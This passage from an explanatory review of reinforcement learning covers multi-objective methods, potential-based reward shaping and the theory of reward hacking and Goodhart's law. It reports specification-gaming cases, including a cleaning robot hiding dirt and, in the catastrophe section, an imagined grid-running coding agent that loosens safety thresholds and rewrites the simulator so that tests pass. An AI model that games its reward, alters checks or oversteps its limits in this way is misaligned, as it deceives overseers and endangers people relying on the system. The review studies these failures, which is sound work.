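2. Multiply the rest by the discount factor, giving (3.6, 0.9) and (1.8, 2.7).
3. Add the immediate reward. The set for turning left is (4.6, 0.9) and (2.8, 2.7).

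If the hospital later chooses (2.8, 2.7), the courier turns left, subtracts the reward it received and divides by 0.9 to get (2, 3). It then aims for that outcome from the next corridor. During training, the agent can choose which action to explore by comparing the hypervolume of each action's set or the number of vectors in it.

The method uses no weights, so it can find policies in the concave parts of a Pareto front. But it has to store a set for every action in every state, and these sets can become large.

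### The Deep Sea Treasure comparison

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared these approaches on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure on a small grid. More valuable treasures lie further away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The version they used has ten treasures and a front with a deep dent. They trained Q-learning with weighted sums and with Chebyshev distance, using 11 evenly spaced weightings for each, and ran Pareto Q-learning once per trial. They averaged the results over ten trials.

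| | Weighted sums | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.7 | 779.3 | 801.8 | 801.8 |
| Sparsity (gaps between solutions) | 343.8 | 259.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Distance from the true front | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

Weighted sums found only the nearest treasure and the most distant one. After discounting, these score (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64) for treasure and time. If w is the weight on treasure, the weighted scores are 2w − 1 and 27.25w − 8.64, which are equal when w is about 0.30. The four weights from 0 to 0.3 therefore select the nearest treasure and the seven from 0.4 to 1 select the most distant, and trying more weights would not have found any of the others.

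Chebyshev distance can in principle select any point on a front, but it usually found only one more solution. Both rules often lost solutions they had found earlier in training. Shah and Jeewa suspect that each rule favours certain regions of the front. Pareto Q-learning settled after about 60,000 steps, whereas the other methods took about 150,000 and had to be trained separately for every weighting.

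These differences barely affect hypervolume. Weighted sums missed eight of the ten solutions but still reached 97% of the true hypervolume. The reference point was 0 for treasure and −50 for time, so the most distant treasure alone covers an area of 18.61 × 41.36, or about 770.

The one solution that Pareto Q-learning left out, which scores (6.78, −7.46), may not belong on the Pareto front. On the standard map, a treasure worth 16 lies nine steps away. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, it scores (6.89, −6.13), which is better on both objectives. Pareto Q-learning therefore seems to have found every solution on the front.

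The solutions that the other methods missed matter to a user who needs a deterministic policy or a compromise on every run. Other users can mix policies instead. A submarine that goes to the most distant treasure on one run in three, and to the nearest on the rest, averages about 6.9 for treasure and −3.5 for time. This is better on both objectives than the extra solution that Chebyshev distance usually found, (1.96, −4.10).

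The second test, Four-Room, has many more states and three objectives, one for each type of shape the agent can collect. Its true Pareto front is unknown. Weighted sums did better than Chebyshev distance, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. For the number of solutions found from 64 weightings, Shah and Jeewa report 12 against 9 in one place and 14 against 11 in another. Pareto Q-learning did not scale to the number of states and actions. Shah and Jeewa's recommendation to move away from repeated runs is therefore based on the small task, and larger tasks need methods that do not store a table.

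### One network for all weights

A neural network can take the weights as an input alongside the state, so the hospital can train one courier and adjust its priorities afterwards by changing the weights. During training, the algorithm draws new weights for each run. It records the reward for each objective separately, so it can also reuse each experience to learn about other weights. Hayes and colleagues describe a method, published by Yang and colleagues in 2019, that also shares behaviour between sets of weights. If behaviour the network has found under one set would score better under another, the method uses it in the update for the second set.

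One common failure is collapse, where the network behaves in nearly the same way whatever the weights. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the network if its behaviour changes too little, or too much, when the weights change. Their method extends PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It applies this limit to each objective separately before using the weights to combine the objectives.

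The method uses this order because the objectives often conflict, as they did in 36% to 53% of training steps. Combining them first cancelled up to 65% of the learning signal. Some of that cancellation is correct, since an action that gains as much speed as it loses safety should count as neutral under equal weights, so the performance results are better evidence for the change. The method had the highest hypervolume and expected utility on all six continuous tasks, and its hypervolume on a simulated humanoid was nearly twice that of the best rival. Without either change, the humanoid network collapsed to a single policy.

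Their largest task has nine objectives, and three of the five rival methods failed to finish it in five days. The new method's hypervolume was 22% higher than the best rival's, but its expected utility was less than 2% higher. Hypervolume can make a small improvement look large because gains on separate objectives multiply. With nine objectives, a gain of about 2% on each becomes a gain of 22% in hypervolume.

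This method still uses weighted sums, so it cannot find policies in the dents of a front. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smooth version of Chebyshev distance instead. They prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one best outcome, which is on the Pareto front and shifts gradually as the weights change. For the courier, the best policy under a weighted sum jumps from cautious to fast as the weight on speed passes 0.5. Under ordinary Chebyshev distance with random policies, the best mixture uses the fast policy in a proportion of runs equal to that weight, so a weight of 0.6 means 60% of runs. The smooth version behaves similarly.

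The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which policies may be random, but it does not cover neural networks. In tests on eight tasks with discrete actions, the neural version had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume. Its lead on expected utility was too small to be conclusive (an average rank of 3.12, against 3.38 for the next best method).

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to provide a policy for any reward, including rewards that are not combinations of the original objectives. The network learns which states different policies lead to separately from how rewarding those states are. When the user supplies a reward, the algorithm uses it to score a sample of recorded experience, then uses the result to select a policy. The method was best or close to best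 on every continuous control task tested. It performed almost as well when training used only a few weightings: each objective alone, and all objectives weighted equally.

A network trained this way on a simulated hopping robot with two objectives could handle three or four without retraining. That could help a hospital that realises after training that it left noise out of the objectives, as long as its records contain enough information to score noise and the courier has tried quiet behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs better exploration in complex environments.

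These three papers do not test their methods against one another, so their results don't show which is best.

### Evolving a population of policies

Evolutionary methods keep a population of policies and improve it over many generations. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, start with random policies and train each one briefly with different weights. In each generation, the algorithm then:

1. divides the space of scores into regions, like slices of a pie;
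2. picks one of the best policies in each region at random;
3. trains it in a direction that should improve every objective;
4. adds the results to the population and updates the list of undominated policies.

The third step uses the gradients, which show how small changes to the policy affect each objective. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and the gradients are (2, 0) for speed and (−1, 1) for safety. Equal weights give the direction (0.5, 0.5), which improves speed but leaves safety unchanged. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the combined gradient shortest, here 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for safety. These give the direction (0.2, 0.6), which improves both objectives at the same rate. If the shortest combined gradient has zero length, no small change can improve both objectives at once, and the policy may be on the front.

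These steps can leave gaps, so half the effort in later generations goes to policies at the edges of the largest gaps. Hu and Luo report better and more stable fronts than earlier methods on seven simulated robot tasks. The hospital would receive several separate courier policies, which take more storage than one network but let staff test each policy before use.

### Knowing what is still missing

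The neural methods above give the hospital no guarantee of how close its set is to complete. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) provides one, even for fronts with dents. Its algorithm repeatedly searches for a policy that beats a given point on every objective, and uses each result to rule out part of the space.

For deterministic couriers, the algorithm first finds fast and cautious, each the best policy for one objective. Any other policy on the front must score between 1 and 10 on both objectives, so an undiscovered policy could be up to 9 points from a known one. The algorithm then searches for a policy that beats (1, 1) and finds moderate. No policy can beat moderate on both objectives, and any policy that moderate dominates can be ignored, so the maximum distance falls to 4. Two more searches, for policies that beat (5, 1) and (1, 4), find nothing, so the front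 is complete.

Each question requires training a policy, and the worst-case number of questions grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the permitted error is a tenth of each objective's range, it is 19 for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. The guarantee holds only if training finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. Neural networks may fail to do so, so Röpke and colleagues add a procedure that corrects earlier answers when a later result contradicts them.

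### Choosing from the front

With two objectives and a handful of policies, the hospital can discuss the scores using a table or graph. This becomes harder as objectives are added, because fewer policies dominate one another. Among 100 policies with unrelated random scores, about 5 would be undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. The number of possible weightings also grows, and in steps of 0.1 there are 11 for two objectives, 286 for four and 43,758 for nine. Hayes and colleagues mention a study of tank purchases that considered seventeen objectives.

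Software can narrow the choice by showing the user two policies at a time and having them pick the better one. It fits a utility function to the answers, assuming that a higher score on any objective is never worse, and then suggests the policy that this function ranks highest. Other methods collect these answers during training, so that the algorithm can stop exploring trade-offs the user dislikes. A designer can also shrink the set by treating policies as equivalent when their scores differ by less than a small amount.

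The scores from training are estimates, so anyone who picks the policy with the best scores tends to pick one whose scores are overestimated. A policy with underestimated scores may never be chosen. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise testing every policy in the set thoroughly before anyone chooses. Staff should also watch the couriers at work, since policies with similar scores can behave differently.

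Careful testing corrects errors in the estimates, but not errors in what the scores measure. Suppose the safety score counts only collisions, and training finds a courier that races past patients without touching them. It scores 9 for speed and 10 for safety, so it dominates both the moderate and cautious couriers. The front now consists of this courier and the fast one. The algorithm has discarded the courier that keeps its distance from patients, so the hospital won't find it by changing the weights or by inspecting every policy on the front.

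## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

The methods described so far assume that the agent receives enough reward to learn from. If the hospital rewards its courier only for completed deliveries, a new courier that moves at random may never receive a reward. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for intermediate progress, such as moving closer to the ward. These can speed up learning, but they can also change which policy is best.

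### Why rare rewards slow learning

Suppose a delivery takes ten correct moves in a row, and an untrained courier picks each move at random from four directions. It will succeed about once in a million runs (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Until its first success, all its policies look equally bad. Even after a success, it has to work out which moves mattered.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle. Its only feedback was a penalty each time it fell. In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds. Randløv attributes the slow learning partly to the sparse feedback. If the agent turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and falls, it is hard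 to tell which movement was the mistake.

She also sees a large advantage in sparse feedback because the trainer only has to say which outcomes are good or bad, not how to achieve them. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned from more than a million games against itself, found a better way to play one opening position than the one experts used.

On some tasks, though, an agent learns nothing from a rare reward. The Lego-stacking agent described in the introduction never learned the full task when it was rewarded only for finished stacks. It succeeded only when its researchers added rewards for reaching, grasping and bringing the bricks together. Some of these rewards caused new problems. For example, one agent avoided stacking its brick because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it earned the reward for stacking.

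### How extra rewards change the goal

In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that they had rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but had not penalised it for riding away. The agent therefore earned rewards on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that the bicycle circled its starting point, although some retellings say it circled the goal.

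Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complained that an earlier reinforcement learning approach had needed 1,700 practice rides and still failed to ride a bicycle in a straight line. About 20 years after the original experiments, researchers with better algorithms trained a single agent to reach the target without shaping, so the need for extra rewards depends partly on the algorithm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since developed a method for training a controller in simulation and transferring it to a real bicycle, using a reward that combines terms for balance, speed and steering.

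Other projects had similar trouble. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. DeepMind describes a boat-racing game in which designers wanted the agent to finish quickly but also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The policy that earned the most reward was to go round in circles hitting blocks.

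A small calculation shows when circling pays. Suppose a courier earns G for reaching its goal, which ends the run, and 1 for each step that takes it closer. A step away earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. When the courier is one step from the goal, finishing earns 1 + G. It could instead step away and come back, forever, which earns:

0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

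If G is below 3.74, the courier never finishes under the best policy. Starting further away doesn't change this, because the courier faces the choice of whether to finish whenever it gets within one step of the goal.

The designer could raise G, but how large it must be depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 49.7, so G must be more than about 48.7. A designer who raises γ to make the courier plan further ahead could therefore cause it to circle again.

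### Potential-based shaping

The courier profits from circling because it earns a reward whenever it approaches the goal and pays nothing when it retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a number that should be higher for more promising states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward:

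F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this extra reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The reason becomes clear when the extra rewards are added up over a run that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens with every later state except the last. After T steps, the total is:

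γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the first term is zero when the final state has a potential of zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀) in both cases, which depends only on where the run started, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy.

For the courier, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Moving from one step away to two then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and moving back earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Repeating these two moves forever gives a discounted total of (−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1 − 0.81) = 1. Finishing from one step away also earns 1 from shaping, plus G.

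| Extra reward | Circling forever | Finishing | Finishing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | G | G > 0 |
| 1 for each step closer | 4.74 | 1 + G | G > 3.74 |
| Potential = −distance | 1 | 1 + G | G > 0 |

Because every policy's return moves by the same amount, the ranking of mediocre and bad policies stays the same too.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the rewards that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The bonus of 1 for each step closer, for example, is harmless when G is large enough, but the designer has to check this for each task and discount factor.

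### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential of a state is the highest expected return the agent can achieve from it. The best action in each state would then earn 0 on average, and any worse action would earn less, so the agent could judge its actions one step at a time. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can still help.

Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such estimates. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to the opposite corner, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore brings the agent roughly 0.8 steps closer on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8. A state 8 steps from the goal has a potential of −10.

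In another test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole trip takes about t steps and the agent has collected n flags, the potential is:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The trip has five stages, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway through the current one. With t = 50, the potential rises from −45 to −35 when the agent collects the first flag, so the agent receives a bonus of 10. A hospital could use the same approach for a courier that has to collect a medicine, pass through a security door and then find the right ward. Some designers of clinical rewards use potentials based on a patient's condition.

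Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way to understand the theorem. The estimated returns in Q-learning usually start at zero. Wiewiora proves that an agent whose estimates start at each state's potential instead makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and receives the shaping rewards. Shaping therefore gives the agent better first guesses, which experience can later correct. If the estimates are stored in a table, a designer can enter these guesses directly. This is harder with a neural network, where changing the estimate for one state also affects others, so shaping rewards are often more convenient.

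*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the designer does not have to invent one for each task. This potential changes as the agent learns, but the paper proves that learning still converges when the agent stores its estimates in a table. The paper also reports faster training on Atari video games, where the agent uses a neural network and the proof does not apply.

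### Shaping with several objectives

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) extended the theorem to vector rewards. Each objective can have its own potential, and the extra rewards cancel separately for each one. On each objective, every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, so a policy that dominated another still does, and the Pareto front contains the same policies.

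Suppose the courier's starting state has a potential of −2 for speed and 3 for safety. Shaping then adds 2 to every speed score and subtracts 3 from every safety score:

| Policy | Original speed, safety | Shaped speed, safety | Worse original score | Worse shaped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10, 1 | 12, −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Moderate | 5, 4 | 7, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cautious | 1, 10 | 3, 7 | 1 | 3 |

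Shaping doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the three policies, because it changes all their totals by the same amount. But the max-min rule chooses the moderate policy from the original scores and the cautious one from the shaped scores. Shaping also makes the moderate policy fail a requirement that safety be at least 4, which it met before. Designers can avoid these changes by applying such rules to the original returns, or by adding the starting state's potential back to the shaped returns first.

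Shaping can also affect how several agents learn to work together. Mannion, Duggan and Howley, in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, explain that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone. But a game may have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach.

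Mannion and colleagues also study difference rewards, which give each agent the performance of the whole system minus what it would have been without that agent. If ten hospital couriers make 50 deliveries and would have made 46 without one of them, that courier's reward is 4. A reward based on all 50 deliveries would mostly reflect the other couriers' work. They prove that difference rewards do not change how an agent's actions rank on each objective when the other agents' actions are fixed. They tested both methods on a simulated beach where tourists of two types chose sections to visit. The objectives were to avoid sections that were too crowded or too empty and to mix the two types. Agents using either method found outcomes on the true Pareto front.

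### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem can fail if a run ends in a state whose potential is not zero. Suppose a courier can end its run by delivering a medicine to the ward, for a reward of 5, or by leaving it at the nurses' station, for 3. Both are one step from the starting state, which has a potential of 0. The designer gives the station a potential of 4, because it is on the way to most wards, and gives the ward 0. With γ = 0.9, leaving the medicine at the station now earns 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, more than the 5 for delivering it. Mannion and colleagues avoid this by adding a final step to an end state with a potential of zero, which subtracts the remaining potential. Runs that end at a fixed time limit need the same correction.

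A second limitation is that the theorem does not ensure that the agent finds the best policy before training stops. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the ward, it may draw the courier into a dead end, where it could spend a long time before learning to go round. An agent that has not trained for long enough can therefore look like one with a faulty reward. Mannion and colleagues note that groups of agents can end up with worse policies under an unsuitable potential than with no shaping.

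Even a sensible potential can give misleading signals at first. With a potential of minus the distance and γ = 0.9, a courier ten steps from its goal earns an extra reward of 1.9 for a step closer, but also 0.1 for a step away. Adding 10 to the potential of every state except the goal changes these rewards to 0.9 and −0.9. The best policy stays the same, but the extra reward for the final step becomes −9 because the goal's potential must stay zero.

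Neural networks weaken the guarantee further, since they only approximate the returns and may settle on a poor policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards. The circling courier example suggests why. Tripling the bonus for a step closer means G must be above 11.2, instead of 3.74, for finishing to be worthwhile. Tripling the potentials makes circling worth 3 and finishing worth 3 + G, so finishing is still better whenever G is positive. This lower sensitivity could save a lot of tuning for a robot whose reward has many terms, even if training takes just as long.

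Finally, shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward even when that reward is wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a small grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The proxy reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, while the true reward counted dirt delivered to the bin. The robot could therefore also earn proxy reward by hiding dirt under a rug. Because random exploration rarely found either way of earning reward, Osei added potential-based shaping that guided the robot towards dirt, and towards the bin when it was carrying some.

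After 500 training runs, the robot achieved a proxy reward of 23 out of 24 and a true reward of 0 out of 4. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none, because shaping helped it reach the dirt and covering it took a single action, whereas delivering it meant picking it up, carrying it to the bin and putting it down. The result comes from one agent on one layout.

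## Why optimising an imperfect reward goes wrong

Early in training, most changes that raise a proxy reward also make the agent better at its real task. Later, when the easy improvements run out, the only way to raise the proxy further may be to give up something it does not measure.

### An objective left out of the reward

Suppose a hospital courier has three hours a night to divide among delivering medicines, delivering meals and collecting laundry. The true value of the night's work is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each task, so each task has diminishing returns. The designer forgot the laundry, so the proxy reward adds up only the square roots for medicines and meals. The courier starts by spending two hours on laundry, and training gradually moves that time to the other tasks.

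| Hours on medicines, meals, laundry | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because the courier was spending too long on laundry, and then falls below its starting level. At the start, moving a minute from laundry to medicines adds about twice as much true value as it loses. Once each task gets an hour, the gain and loss are equal, and after that each minute moved loses more than it adds. Anyone who checked the true value only during the first half of training would have concluded that the proxy worked.

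In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an agent optimising a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes people value. People prefer more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could give up some of it to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes.

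The lowest possible level need not be a disaster. The courier cannot spend less than zero hours on laundry, so the hospital's loss is limited. A further theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. It has two conditions:

- For every level of true value u, the set of states that are feasible and at least as good as u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
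- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If both conditions hold, fully optimising any continuous proxy that increases with each of its attributes brings the true value down to u or less, however low u is. How far the omitted attribute must be able to fall depends on u and the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

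To see what the conditions do, suppose the omitted attribute is patients' trust, which the courier can reduce below zero to save time. Let an amount x of each attribute be worth 1 − e^(−x), which also has diminishing returns. One unit of each gives a true value of 1.90. If trust can fall only to 0, full optimisation leaves a true value of 1.55. If it can fall to −1, the result is 0.01, and at −3 it is −17.2. If instead every unit is worth the same, the true value is just the total, so it stays at 3 however little trust is left. Compactness fails here because trust can fall forever without lowering the total.

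Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system, using invented numbers. The system's designers measure advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four attributes, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of the attributes' squares at or below 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Optimising any other pair would give the same total.

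According to one reviewer's summary, the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) is that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The theorem assumes that the real world contains such a region and that the agent can reach it. The conference's meta-review also recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. The agent in the model optimises one fixed proxy forever, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the guaranteed loss disappears if the agent leaves the omitted attributes alone or people keep revising the proxy.

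### Proxies that can never mislead

An omitted objective is only one kind of error. Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are safe whatever the error. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under two rewards, the pair is hackable, as defined in the introduction, when there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise it is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may fail to distinguish two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

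Two rewards are automatically unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can act at random, two rewards that are "unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all (stationary) policies" must be equivalent in any environment with finitely many states and actions. (A stationary policy depends only on the current state.) A useful proxy is therefore unhackable only if it already ranks every policy correctly.

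In the cleaning robot example from the introduction, cleaning each of the three rooms gives a true reward of 1, and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. This pair of rewards is unhackable if the robot must make a fixed choice of rooms, but hackable if it can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second has the higher true return.

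The general result rests on the same fact as Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums, that expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. If policies are placed on a map according to their visit counts, linearity means that each reward's return either rises steadily in one direction or is the same everywhere. When the proxy and true returns rise in different directions, some small step on the map raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Random policies leave room for small steps in every direction, so the agent could take that one. The only exceptions are when both returns rise in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent, and when one return is the same for every policy, which makes that reward trivial.

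Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help, and neither does restricting it to almost deterministic policies, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. The result changes if the agent must choose from a finite list, such as all deterministic policies. As long as at least two policies on the list have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof works by gradually changing the reward until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the pair ties, and a reward that only adds ties is still unhackable.

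An unhackable proxy exists, but a designer may not be able to recognise it. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. This pair is unhackable for deterministic policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but a lower true reward (2.5 against 3). The designer needs to know the true values to tell these cases apart, and a designer who knew them would have little need for a proxy.

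### How much damage a hackable reward does

Almost every proxy is hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable is little help in predicting whether a particular project will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never find the policies they rank differently. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward misranks a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

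An error in the reward can also cause harm without the model hacking the reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, and one harmful kind gives a bad output a mediocre proxy reward. Suppose a model's outputs initially average 0.3 on the proxy, a bad output scores 0.5 and the best output scores 1. If the bad output starts out much more common than the best one, training makes it even more common, because 0.5 is above average. Progress may then stall for a long time, even though the proxy ranks the best output first.

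To separate poor results from disastrous ones, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares the agent with two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a world whose state had nothing to do with their preferences. In the video game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that a player has spent months building, and the orthogonal value that of a landscape of random blocks. For a number η between 0 and 1, a value V is η-catastrophic if:

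V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

If the baseline is worth 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might reduce the total to 99.9, which is catastrophic only to degree 0.001. An agent that reduces the total to 20 has destroyed 80% of what people had. The scale uses the orthogonal value as its lower reference point, rather than the worst possible outcome, because the usual worry is that misaligned AI will be indifferent to what people want, not malicious.

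Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* when a misspecified reward would lead to catastrophe. They note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix each one. They are concerned about a very capable agent whose fixed reward depends only on outcomes. In one imagined case, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to do any of this.

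Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent's average performance to stay above a safety threshold:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. D measures how far the safety threshold v lies above q, a value that reflects what the agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward:

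D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, D is about 2.3 and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which a large company could supply. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far greater, because an outcome in their model is the entire future record of what the agent observes. Identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them in case most were unattainable. For D to be that large, q would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

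Much therefore depends on how far knowledge of one outcome carries over to others. The theorem assumes that none does, because each outcome's reward is independent of the rest. A second version lets outcomes within a group share a reward, but the groups are still independent. People who know that blackouts are bad can judge many futures they have never seen, and a reward learned from their judgements might generalise in the same way to some extent. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of this to later work. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they also drop the idea of measuring catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because that depends on non-obvious facts about the environment.

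They also prove a more encouraging result. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy with that much information leads to a better policy than one chosen with no information, provided the agent optimises the proxy only gently. The result assumes that some policies that look equally good beforehand are in fact better than others.

### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

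Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy for it.

Suppose a courier has six hours. A careless delivery takes one hour and a careful one takes two. The hospital values only careful deliveries, but the proxy counts both kinds equally. The courier starts with one of each, which uses three hours. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to increase both kinds together, until the courier makes two of each and has no time left. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace each careful delivery with two careless ones.

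| Careless, careful deliveries | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6, 0 | 6 | 0 |

The time limit acts as a boundary. Before reaching it, the courier moves straight in the direction the proxy favours. This also raises the true reward, because that direction is less than 90 degrees (here 45) from the one the true reward favours. At the boundary, the courier has to move along it instead, which can lower the true reward. In a real problem, the boundaries are the sides of the set of all possible visit counts. Each new boundary turns the agent further from its original direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

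A small difference in the proxy can change which behaviour the agent moves towards. If careless deliveries counted for slightly less than half as much as careful ones, the courier would move towards making three careful deliveries, with a true reward of 3. If they counted for slightly more than half, it would end up making six careless deliveries, with a true reward of 0.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. Their small simulated environments included grids, cliffs and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward at random, mixed it with another random reward in different proportions to make proxies, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Because the proxies were random mixtures, this figure does not estimate how often a reward written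 by an engineer would fail. Even when the true reward did not fall, the agent had not necessarily found the best policy.

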